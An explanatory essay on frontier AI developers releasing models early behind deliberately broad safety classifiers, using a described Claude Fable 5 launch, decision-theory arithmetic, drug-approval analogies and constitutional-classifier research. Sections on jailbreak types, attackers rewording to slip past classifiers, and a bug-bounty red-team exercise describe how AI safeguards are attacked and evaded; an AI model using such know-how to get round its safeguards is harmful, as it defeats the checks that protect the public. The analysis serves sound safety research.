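# Releasing Frontier AI Models Early Behind Broad, Imperfect Safeguards

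## What it means to release a model early behind broad safeguards

The companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, test each new one for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. A developer that finds such abilities has to decide who may use the model and for what. It can release the model to the general public immediately, with automatic blocks on dangerous subjects that are broad enough to stop many harmless requests too. A student's question about how viruses copy themselves may then be blocked along with a request for help with a weapon. The developer accepts this for a while and promises to narrow the blocks as it gets better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

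A developer following this strategy releases a capable model to the general public, deliberately makes its safeguards too broad, and promises to narrow them. The promise matters as much as the other two parts because it makes the block a provisional safeguard, meaning a restriction that the developer expects to revise. The developer can also point to the promise when asking biologists to put up with a filter that even the developer considers too broad.

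### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, a US AI company, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and was unusually open about the tradeoff involved. The company described the model as more capable than any it had made generally available, and warned that people could misuse its skills, in cybersecurity for instance, to cause serious damage. Anthropic wrote in the launch post that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. In biology and chemistry, its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", so an older model would answer most requests in those fields for the time being. Anthropic said it hoped "to narrow these safeguards as soon as possible".

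Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long safety document that accompanied the launch, says the company put the robustness and coverage of its filters first so that it could launch sooner, and would improve their precision afterwards. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), published the same day, tells software developers that the safeguards were "tuned first for robustness", and that this brought them the model's abilities sooner in all other areas.

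Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that the company had knowingly launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. By Anthropic's own estimate, waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". A company that sells access has reasons to prefer an early launch. Still, the estimate is consistent with the arrival of the first narrower biology filter about two months after the release, although professional biology research remained blocked even then.

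For some time, Anthropic had blocked its models from answering only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In the launch post, Anthropic said it needed broader blocking because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research outside that set, and because models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of small viruses used to carry gene therapies into the body. Without specific training for the task, Anthropic's newest models beat specialised protein models. The skill is useful for designing therapies, but Anthropic feared that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

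OpenAI did something similar in September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release of GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber ability in the company's risk framework, and described stronger protections against harmful use. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work. Fable 5 is the clearer case because Anthropic put all three parts in writing on launch day.

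### The alternatives

A developer can hold the model back, but then nobody outside the company can misuse it or benefit from it. This delays access even for people who have no interest in the dangerous subjects. An accountant, for example, has to wait for the new model until the developer has solved a problem about virology.

A developer can also give the model only to vetted users. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers under the name Project Glasswing. Such programmes, known as trusted access, let some people use the abilities the developer is worried about, based on who they are. They grow slowly because someone has to check each applicant, and ordinary users, such as an accountant, still can't use the model.

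The remaining alternative is general release with narrow safeguards, which stop only the requests that look most dangerous. Anthropic chose this for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and explained in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that the safeguards block only "a narrow set of higher-risk requests." This choice is easier to defend for Opus 5, which is less capable in biology than Fable 5. Narrow safeguards for a more dangerous model have to be accurate on the day of release, and it takes time to make them accurate.

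With Fable 5, Anthropic first tried to avoid a broad safeguard on requests about building frontier AI models by using one that users could not see. In an explanation that Willison reproduced on his weblog, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrow and ready sooner, with very few false alarms. Within days, the company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible. This helps explain why the other safeguards are broad, since a developer that wants to move quickly and be open about what it blocks has little choice but to block less precisely.

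A developer can use these options together. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic released it on the same day to vetted partners only. So in June Anthropic was choosing among combinations of these options. TechSpot quoted Anthropic's Penn at the launch as saying that the chosen approach "emerged as the most viable and the best one", even without a perfect solution for every use at the start.

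### How a request passes through a classifier

The blocks in Fable 5 come from safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and stop those they rate as dangerous. Developers also train the main model to refuse harmful requests, and they look for patterns of misuse afterwards.

Anthropic described a two-stage check for cybersecurity. A probe, which is a detector that reads the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic. Whatever it flags goes to a second language model specially trained to recognise harmful exchanges, and the two results together determine whether the conversation stops. The second check, which takes more computation, therefore runs only on traffic that already looks suspicious. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists files, web search results and stored memory among the things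 the classifiers review, so text that the user never wrote can trigger a block.

Classifiers commonly score each request and block those that score above a threshold. The threshold works like the sensitivity setting on an airport metal detector. Suppose 1,000 passengers walk through, 10 of them with a knife, and the detector beeps at 9 of those 10 and at 99 of the other 990.

- **Recall** is the share of harmful cases that the system catches. Here it is 9 out of 10, or 90%.
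- A **false positive** is a harmless case that the system stops, such as a passenger with a large belt buckle. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases stopped: 99 out of 990, or 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of stopped cases that really were harmful. Here it is 9 out of 108, or about 8%.

The last two figures are easy to confuse. The detector beeps at only one in ten innocent passengers, but eleven of every twelve beeps are false alarms because so few passengers carry knives. A more sensitive setting would detect more knives but also more belt buckles. Similarly, lowering a classifier's threshold raises recall but also blocks more harmless requests. How low to set it depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a needless block, and decision theory gives a formula for this comparison.

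A safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that a developer deliberately blocks in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Many British shops do something similar when they ask for proof of age from anyone who looks under 25, although the legal age for buying alcohol is 18. The staff know that most of the people they ask are old enough, but they ask anyway so that they sell to fewer children by mistake. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published as the model returned from a suspension under US export controls, Anthropic wrote that it had made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. When it released the successor model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic explained that it had again chosen a wide margin for the cyber safeguards while it continued to improve the classifiers.

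Dual-use material, which is useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, lies beyond the margin. Anthropic gives two examples from medicine. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. The wording of a request may not reveal its purpose, and capable attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

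Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on something outside the area it means to cover, which includes dual-use biology. By that definition, the classifier works correctly when it blocks a vaccine researcher's virology question, even though the question is harmless and the block is a false positive in the ordinary sense. A developer that promises to narrow a safeguard that is "too broad" may therefore mean that it will block less of the work surrounding dual-use biology, which requires a better classifier. Or it may mean that it will allow some dual-use work, which requires a decision about the risk or about whom to trust. The August update reduced blocks on the surrounding work but left virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked.

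A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they reach. A minor one gets only into the safety margin or slightly beyond it, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. This gives Anthropic another argument for a wide margin, because an attacker who gets just past the boundary finds mostly harmless material. The argument holds for small breaches but not for universal jailbreaks, which reach the dangerous material as well as the margin.

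How much harm a false positive does depends partly on what happens after the block. With Fable 5, a less capable model usually takes over the request, which is called a fallback. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice, an Opus model answers, and the conversation stays with Opus unless the user switches back. If the block comes partway through an answer, the fallback model can continue from the text already on the screen. Companies that build their own software on Fable 5 have to set up fallback themselves. Bricken and colleagues warn them to switch it on in every request, because a blocked request without it comes back as a refusal. The same false positive may therefore give a chat user a somewhat worse answer but halt a program whose developers did not prepare for it. Fallback also protects people only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous task.

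### Provisional approval of drugs

Medicine has a much older version of early release with further work required. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis. The FDA describes the steps in *Project Confirm*, a public account of such approvals for cancer drugs. A company first shows that its drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for what patients care about. In cancer this is usually tumour shrinkage, which a trial can often measure long before it can tell whether patients live longer. If the FDA judges the effect "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", the company may sell the drug, with a notice on the label that continued approval may depend on further proof. The company must then complete a confirmatory trial, by a date agreed with the agency, to show that patients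 benefit. If the trial succeeds, the approval becomes a traditional one. If it fails, the company may withdraw the drug, or the FDA may do so after a public hearing, though the agency sometimes leaves a drug on the market while another trial runs. The European Union's counterpart is the conditional marketing authorisation, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) describes as valid for one year and renewable, with specific obligations to finish existing studies or start new ones.

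Releasing an AI model early resembles accelerated drug approval in that people get something valuable before its maker has resolved a known doubt about it, and the maker promises to resolve that doubt later. In its draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), the FDA concedes that patients may bear the risks of a drug that never proves its benefit, and presents the confirmatory trial as the way to offset this. Regulators have watched drug companies keep or break such promises for more than thirty years, while the AI record covers months. With a drug, the evidence of benefit is provisional and the later trial may lead to withdrawal, whereas with Fable 5 the restriction is provisional and Anthropic has promised that its later work will loosen it.

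## The arithmetic of blocking too much and releasing too soon

A developer that releases a model early behind broad safeguards has to decide how much to block and when to release. Each decision is a tradeoff between two kinds of mistake, and simple algebra can show what it depends on. But several of the quantities are guesses, and a different guess can reverse the answer.

### When to block a request

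Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. If the developer answers a harmful request, the result is a harm H. If it blocks a harmless one, the user bears a cost c, perhaps some lost time. Answering therefore costs pH on average, and blocking costs (1 − p)c. Blocking is cheaper when pH is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

p > c / (c + H)

This is a special case of the general rule for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to assign each case to the class with the lowest expected loss. If H is 9,999 times as large as c, the developer should block every request with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Almost all requests just above that threshold are harmless, but the developer should still block them. A large number of false positives therefore doesn't prove that a developer has set its classifier badly.

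H is the expected harm from one missed request, which is far smaller than the damage from the worst imaginable attack. If a missed request raises the chance of a $1 billion attack by 1 in 100,000, H is $10,000. H excludes any harm the attacker could have done without the model. Similarly, the first criterion in Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools.

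Falling back to a weaker model instead of refusing lowers c. Suppose a refusal takes ten minutes of the user's time and a weaker model's answer takes only one. Then c is a tenth of its former size, and the threshold in the example drops from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000. A developer with a good fallback should therefore block more requests than a developer that can only refuse.

But the weaker model may also help the attacker a little. If its answer would still cause harm F, then blocking prevents only H − F, and the threshold becomes c / (c + H − F). If the weaker model is just as useful to the attacker, F equals H and there is no reason to block. A fallback good enough to satisfy a biologist is probably of some use to a bioterrorist too, so improving it both lowers c and raises F.

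The value of c also varies widely between users. An accountant who trips a biology filter by accident loses a minute, whereas a virologist may be unable to use the model for work. A single threshold applies equally to both. Trusted access handles people like the virologist separately, because a block disrupts their work more and, once someone has checked who they are, their requests are less likely to be harmful.

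### Two settings compared

A developer chooses among classifier settings, each with its own recall and false positive rate. In an invented example, users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Harmful requests missed, on average | 1 | 0.1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 1,000 | about 50,000 |
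| Precision | 0.9% (1 block in 112) | 0.02% (1 block in 5,050) |

Setting B catches 0.9 more harmful requests than setting A and blocks about 49,000 more harmless ones, or about 54,400 for each extra harmful request caught. B is therefore better only if H is more than 54,400 times c. If a needless block costs a user $1, a missed request must do more than $54,400 of expected harm for B to be better. For the $1 billion attack, this means a miss must raise the attack's probability by more than about 1 in 18,000. If a fallback reduces the cost of a block to 10 cents, the threshold falls to about 1 in 180,000. Estimating such a probability to within a factor of ten seems very hard, and an error of that size could change which setting is better.

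Comparing setting B only with having no classifier makes it look better than it is. B catches 9.9 harmful requests for 50,000 harmless blocks, so it beats no classifier once H exceeds about 5,050 times c. But when H is between 5,050 and 54,400 times c, B is still worse than A. A developer defending a broad filter therefore has to show what the extra blocking adds over a narrower one. A setting between the two might well beat both, because some of the 49,000 extra requests B blocks are more suspicious than others.

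The result also depends on how many requests are harmful. If 100 in the million are harmful instead of 10, the number of harmless requests blocked for each extra harmful one caught falls to about 5,400. If only 1 is harmful, it rises to about 544,000. Developers do not know how many requests are harmful either, because they cannot count the ones that nobody noticed.

Precision is very low at both settings, for the same reason as with the metal detector. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found that false alarms also limit the usefulness of systems that monitor computer networks for break-ins. How much this matters depends on what follows an alarm. If a person has to investigate each one, 5,050 alarms per real attack is unworkable. If an older model answers instead, that many may be tolerable. A developer that wants to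 close accounts or call the police needs much better evidence than a single block from setting B.

### Attackers who adapt

The example treats each harmful request as a single attempt, but a blocked attacker can reword the request and try again, so both settings protect less well than their recall suggests. At a recall of 90%, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. At 99%, the chance is just under 10% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

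Retrying strengthens the case for the broader setting, at least at first. If ten attackers make ten attempts each, setting B stops five or six more of them than setting A. It blocks about 8,800 harmless requests for each additional attacker stopped, far fewer than the 54,400 without retries.

Real attempts are not independent, however. Each visible refusal or fallback notice shows attackers which wordings fail. Once they find a wording that the classifier handles badly, they can reuse and share it, and the classifier's average recall no longer matters. A universal jailbreak could push recall close to zero at both settings, and the 49,000 extra blocks would then stop almost no additional attacks. Anthropic expects people to find some jailbreaks in its models and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. It relies on making successful attacks difficult and on other defences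 behind the classifier. Closing accounts that trigger many blocks helps by limiting how often someone can try.

A wide safety margin also helps against people who disguise their requests. A cyber request to Fable 5 has to look very clearly safe to get through, so an attacker has to disguise a harmful one more heavily, which may make the answer less useful.

Recall measured on ordinary traffic is a poor measure of how well a classifier stops skilled attackers. A developer can calculate it only from the harmful requests it has identified, and it is least likely to identify those from the most skilled attackers. Past traffic also reflects attempts to get around the safeguards in place at the time, rather than the settings now being considered. To choose between settings, a developer needs to know how much each one catches when capable people know about the classifier and keep trying to get past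 it.

### Releasing now or waiting

The second decision is when to release. Suppose a released model brings a benefit b and does an expected harm h each week, with the harm coming through gaps in its safeguards. Each week the developer improves the safeguards, which cuts the weekly harm by a fraction u if the public is using the model and by a fraction w if it is still in the laboratory.

If the developer releases now, the harm over the model's life is h in the first week, h(1 − u) in the second, h(1 − u)² in the third, and so on. For a model with a long life this adds up to h/u. Waiting one week first reduces every term by the fraction w, so it prevents harm of wh/u, and it costs one week of benefit. Another week of waiting is therefore worthwhile when

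h × (w/u) > b

If safeguards improve as quickly in the laboratory as in use, the developer should wait until weekly harm no longer exceeds weekly benefit. Suppose instead that the weekly benefit is 100 and that safeguards improve by 20% a week in use but only 5% a week in the laboratory. Because the model gets safer much faster in use, the developer should then release it as soon as weekly harm falls below 400, even though it will do more harm than good in its first weeks. If weekly harm starts at 1,000, the developer should wait 18 weeks.

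Broad safeguards let a developer avoid the wait. Suppose that blocking a whole subject reduces the initial weekly harm from 1,000 to 100 and the weekly benefit from 100 to 90. Releasing immediately is now clearly right, though a tenth of the benefit is lost until the developer can narrow the block. This is the best argument for how Anthropic released Fable 5, which it estimated would otherwise have been delayed by weeks or months.

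The case depends heavily on u, which measures how fast the harm from missed attacks falls, being larger than w, and there are reasons to doubt that it is much larger. Real use gives a developer plenty of information about false positives, since annoyed users complain, but much less about missed attacks, because a successful attacker has no reason to report one. Early release may thus be a good way to learn how to narrow a filter but a fairly poor way to learn whether it misses attacks. Developers can also learn about missed attacks without a general release, by hiring people to attack the safeguards or by giving the model to vetted users first.

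Waiting also looks better if attackers learn faster from the release than the developer does, since the weekly harm may then rise. Unless what the developer learns carries over to the next model, waiting also looks better for a model that will be obsolete in a few months, because little time remains to make up for harm done in the first weeks.

### When harm is irreversible

The calculation so far treats harm as a series of weekly losses that society can recover from, but some harm cannot be undone. A hospital can restore its computers after an attack, whereas nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading.

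Irreversible harm makes h larger. A weekly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an event that causes harm of 1,000,000 gives an expected harm of 100 a week, as much as the whole benefit in the example. Irreversible harm also removes the remedy that early release relies on, which is to tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model after a run of small incidents. If the first clear sign of trouble is a catastrophe, withdrawal comes too late. Being able to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers does not help much, because that reverses the release but not the harm.

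Economists have studied such choices since *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered projects with uncertain environmental costs. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates the argument in a form that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that flooding a valley for a dam cannot be undone and would earn 10 now. Later, there is an 80% chance that the dam will earn 100 and a 20% chance that it will lose 200 because the valley turns out to contain something valuable.

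The later period is worth 40 on average, which is 80% of 100 minus 20% of 200. Building now is therefore worth 50, while building later without learning anything is worth 40, so the planner should build now. But suppose the planner will learn the truth about the valley before the later period begins. A planner who waits can then build only if the news is good, which makes waiting worth 80% of 100, or 80. That is more than the 50 from building now. Economists call the 40 points that learning adds to the value of waiting the quasi-option value.

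Building now can be the better choice even when it is irreversible. If the dam earned 50 in the first period instead of 10, building now would be worth 90, which is more than waiting would be worth. Arrow and Fisher accepted that this could happen, but argued that a planner who overlooks future information will undervalue waiting. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, makes the opportunity to learn a condition for adjusting for the value of that information, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. A developer that holds a model back therefore gains this value only if it uses the time to improve its safeguards or study the risk.

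Later economists found cases in which the prospect of learning should make people less cautious, and disagreed about how common such cases are. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reviewed this work in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* and concluded that the original result holds widely. They considered the two real exceptions rather special and probably unimportant in practice.

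A more serious objection for AI concerns where the information comes from. Arrow and Fisher assumed that it arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds the dam. In 1984 Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, pointed out that sometimes people can learn only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that this strengthens the case for some development, and gave the example of offshore oil, where a company has to drill to find out how much there is. They thought research could more often answer questions about environmental damage, and that even where it could not, a small amount of development might be enough to learn the answer.

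*Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) includes both sources of information: some may arrive on its own, and developing more of the resource makes further information more likely. The best choice is then often to develop only part of the resource, whereas in Arrow and Fisher's model it is always to develop all or none of it. For a dangerous AI model, the closest equivalent to partial development is a release to vetted users or a general release with the riskiest subjects blocked.

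### Two economic models of AI adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They imagine an economy in which each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors already using it will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none will come. The best policy is then to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage.

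In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster lies ahead, and if so it arrives after 20 years on average. Damage in an affected sector is between one and five times its output, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. The faster-growing technology spreads more slowly because potential damage grows along with its abilities, and because a short delay matters less when the future benefits are so large.

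Learning from the absence of disasters is also slow. With these figures, 20 years without one reduce the estimated chance of a disaster only from 20% to about 8%. An AI developer learns very little about this kind of risk from a few months without a catastrophe, although it may learn a lot about everyday misuse.

One policy that Acemoglu and Lensman propose, a regulatory sandbox, resembles Fable 5's biology filter. Low-risk sectors may use the technology freely, while the most dangerous ones have to wait until it looks reasonably safe. They prove that some such policy improves on an unregulated market whenever companies ignore part of the damage they might cause. This supports releasing a model for most purposes while blocking a few subjects. For an AI model, though, a classifier has to decide which subject a question belongs to, and a person can disguise a dangerous question as a harmless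 one from another field.

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that they assume society learns at the same speed no matter how widely it adopts the technology, and that they leave out safeguards against misuse. They write that faster adoption can become optimal if such safeguards work.

Gans (2024) answered them in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* by changing the first assumption. In his version, people discover harms by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. He calls this learning by doing, in contrast to "lab learning", which needs no public use.

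Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4. A planner who thinks there is a 35% chance that it is harmful expects a net loss of 0.4 from using it for one period (1 − 0.35 × 4). If the planner would learn nothing from using AI, the planner should not use it. But if one period of full use reveals whether AI is harmful, and the planner can then stop, there is a 65% chance of a safe benefit of 1 in the next period. If the planner values that period at 90% of the present one, this chance is worth 0.585, which is more than the expected loss of 0.4.

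Gans compares adoption in the first period with what a planner would choose if no learning were possible. "Optimistic" means that the planner initially expects benefits to exceed harm.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| People learn by using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| People learn in the laboratory | No change | Optimists should slow down; no change for pessimists |

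On this analysis, the case for early release is strongest when the developer can learn only from use and can reverse its decision. A developer can withdraw access to a hosted model, but it cannot undo a catastrophe. Gans thinks laboratory learning works well for drugs and buildings but less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology, as attackers certainly do. The argument still does not carry over neatly to a model released with biology blocked, because there is almost no biological use to learn from. The developer sees the questions people ask and can study which blocks were needless, but it does not see what people would have done with the answers.

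Gans also finds that measures to limit harm can reduce the value of learning by doing, because less damage is left to avoid. A developer with a very broad safeguard therefore has a weaker case for releasing early to learn, and has to justify early release by the benefits in the subjects it leaves open. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study another option, testing before general adoption, which Gans says can keep public exposure close to zero.

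### Approval with the option to withdraw

Drug regulators usually learn about a drug both before and after its release. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models both stages. A planner starts out unsure whether a product is good or bad. Before release, testing costs money but does not harm the public. After release, information keeps arriving at no direct cost, but a bad product harms the public for as long as it stays on sale.

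The best policy has three cut-off points for the planner's confidence that the product is good. Before release, the planner abandons the product if confidence falls below the lowest point and releases it if confidence rises above the highest. After release, the planner withdraws it if confidence falls below a point in between. It can therefore be right to keep selling a product despite doubts that would have prevented its release, even if this looks like regulatory inertia. The reason is that withdrawal is final in the model, so the planner can't withdraw the product and then run more tests.

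A developer can often suspend an AI model, change the safeguards and release it again, so it has less reason to tolerate serious doubts after launch. The formal model also assumes a steady flow of news. This fits catastrophic misuse poorly, because months may pass with no sign of a problem. It fits needless blocks and minor jailbreaks much better, because they happen often enough to count.

An unregulated company in this model would release its product without testing and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. Henry and colleagues compare three remedies: making the company pay for harm (liability), ordering withdrawals, and requiring approval in advance. The best mix depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the company. If those benefits are small, the best policy combines liability with normal approval standards. If they are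 large, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, it is better to approve products more easily and drop liability, so that companies aren't discouraged from doing the research at all.

This gives some support to lenient approval of AI models with large public benefits. But leniency is meant to encourage costly research that companies would otherwise skip, and that reason is weak when several companies are already racing to release similar models.

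Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, consider activities that are costly to undo and whose effects become clear only once they are under way. They ask when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. Such a promise can make sense for mergers because breaking up a merged company is expensive. Changing a classifier costs less, which favours approving an AI safeguard provisionally and reviewing it later.

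### What companies leave out

All of these calculations include losses and gains to everyone, whereas a company has reason to count mainly its own. Customers annoyed by needless blocks may leave, so the company bears the cost c, but much of the harm H falls on strangers. A company that cared only about profit would therefore block too little. It would also release too early, because taking customers from a rival benefits the company and does little for society. So the profit motive alone would not lead one to expect the broad filter on Fable 5, though it might explain the early launch. Fear of regulation and of a public disaster can instead make a company block more than the calculations justify.

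*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models who should investigate a product's possible harms. In the model, a company can investigate before release, but only by diverting resources from developing the product. A regulator can investigate only after the product is on the market. Investigation should fall mainly to whichever can do it more cheaply.

Getting companies to do their share of investigating dangers is difficult. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose dangers are unknown but fines a company that uncovers a danger. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products whose dangers are unknown, but a company that documents the danger pays a fine that wipes out its profit. Companies have no financial reason to investigate in either case. To encourage investigation, the regulator has to act differently, for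 example by limiting fines for large harms that a company has disclosed.

Competition makes each company investigate less, since a company that spends resources on safety may lose its lead. Total investigation can still rise, because more companies are doing some. Figueroa and colleagues find that whether it rises depends on how much luck affects which company wins. If the winner is largely a matter of chance, companies worry less about falling behind and can be more careful. If the company that spends most on its product almost always wins, they investigate less, and the regulator has to find the harms after release.

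In a later paper, Gans finds that rules applied after the fact, especially liability, work better than advance restrictions in many situations. Liability would make a developer count more of H when it sets its threshold and chooses its release date. It works less well for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Developers cite these same harms when they block a whole subject.

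## What tests before release can show about a safety classifier

Before a developer can set a threshold or a release date, it needs to estimate how many harmless requests its classifier will block and how many harmful ones it will miss. Tests can measure needless blocks fairly well before release, because harmless requests are plentiful. Missed attacks are harder to measure, because their number depends on who attacks the model and how hard they try.

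### From a written list to a classifier

Anthropic published its basic method in January 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues). The method starts with a written list, called a constitution, of content that a model may and may not produce. In the list for chemical weapons, permitted content included school chemistry and common medicines, and forbidden content included purifying restricted chemicals.

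The team then had a language model without safety training write questions and answers for each category on the list, to use as training examples. The researchers made these more varied by translating them, rewording them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, and they added ordinary harmless text. They trained two classifiers on this material. One judges the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the main model writes it, so the system can stop the answer partway through.

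A developer that works this way can change the list, generate new examples and retrain without waiting for real attacks. The permitted half of the list reduces false positives, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might flag all chemistry. But the examples leave out any kind of request that the researchers didn't anticipate and their models didn't generate.

Anthropic later published the list of four categories that Fable 5's cyber classifiers are based on. The classifiers should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and all high-risk dual-use work, such as breaking into a network to test its defences. As a safety margin, they also block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use work, such as looking for software flaws that other tools can already find. They should allow harmless work such as debugging.

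Even a detailed list leaves hard cases. A professional testing a bank's defences and a criminal attacking the bank may send the same request, so Anthropic blocks both until it can better check who is asking. The list also treats searching for software flaws as high-risk only when other widely available models could not find the same flaws. The correct decision therefore depends partly on what rival models can do, and may change when a competitor releases a better model.

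### Choosing the threshold

Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds by first limiting false positives. They allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra blocking on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, and up to 5% on single questions from the same source. They set a third limit for OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that look harmful. Among the settings that met all three limits, they picked the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts.

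Suppose a classifier has three possible settings and the developer will accept a false positive rate of at most 0.5%.

| Setting | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Strict evidence needed to block | 0.1% | 80% |
| Moderate evidence needed | 0.4% | 93% |
| Weak evidence needed | 2% | 97% |

The developer chooses the middle setting because the last one exceeds the limit. This method is easy to use and doesn't require anyone to estimate the harm of a catastrophe. But it ignores the harm from a missed request, H in the earlier formula. A developer using the same limit would choose the same setting for a model that can barely pass a chemistry exam and for one that can help design a virus. Developers can correct for this by accepting a higher limit for more dangerous models, as Anthropic in effect did with Fable 5 when it prioritized coverage over precision.

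### The 2025 prototype

To test the classifiers against human attackers, Sharma and colleagues organised a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws), and about 183 actively took part. Each tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with up to $15,000 on offer for a jailbreak that worked on all ten.

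A language model graded the attackers' answers by comparing them with what the attacked model wrote without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half as much detail. The attackers knew how the system was built and could resubmit once after hearing which answers had passed. A real attacker would get less help.

Nobody got the model to answer all ten questions, in what the researchers estimated was more than 3,000 hours of work. When the researchers required half as much detail as the unguarded model gave, nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions. When they required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to more than five. The results depended heavily on the choice of questions, since over 30 reports succeeded on the easiest and only four on the hardest. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak,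 but this was caused by a mistake in how the team had connected the classifier to the model. A good classifier can still fail as part of a badly built system, so testers need to attack the whole product.

This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more precise version, aimed only at chemical weapons. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it led to about 19 more refusals than the model gave without classifiers, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Running the model with it took 23.7% more compute. In automated tests, it stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the model alone.

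The two main results therefore come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that blocked nearly half of everything, but the version that blocked very little was tested only with automated attacks. The increase of 0.38 points is also an average, and the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

### The 2026 successor

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described an Anthropic system that needs less computation and reads the request and the answer together. Like Fable 5's later cyber safeguard, it has two stages, a probe followed by a language model. The probe needs little computation because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. In one example in the paper, it takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each piece of text, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate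 language model.

When the probe flags a harmless exchange, the mistake usually uses only a little extra computing, since the user never notices the second check. The developer can therefore set a low threshold for flagging and let the second stage clear most of what the probe flags.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic tested the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where the classifiers recorded their decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it examined.

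Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. "Serious findings" in the table are attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious findings by the red team | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
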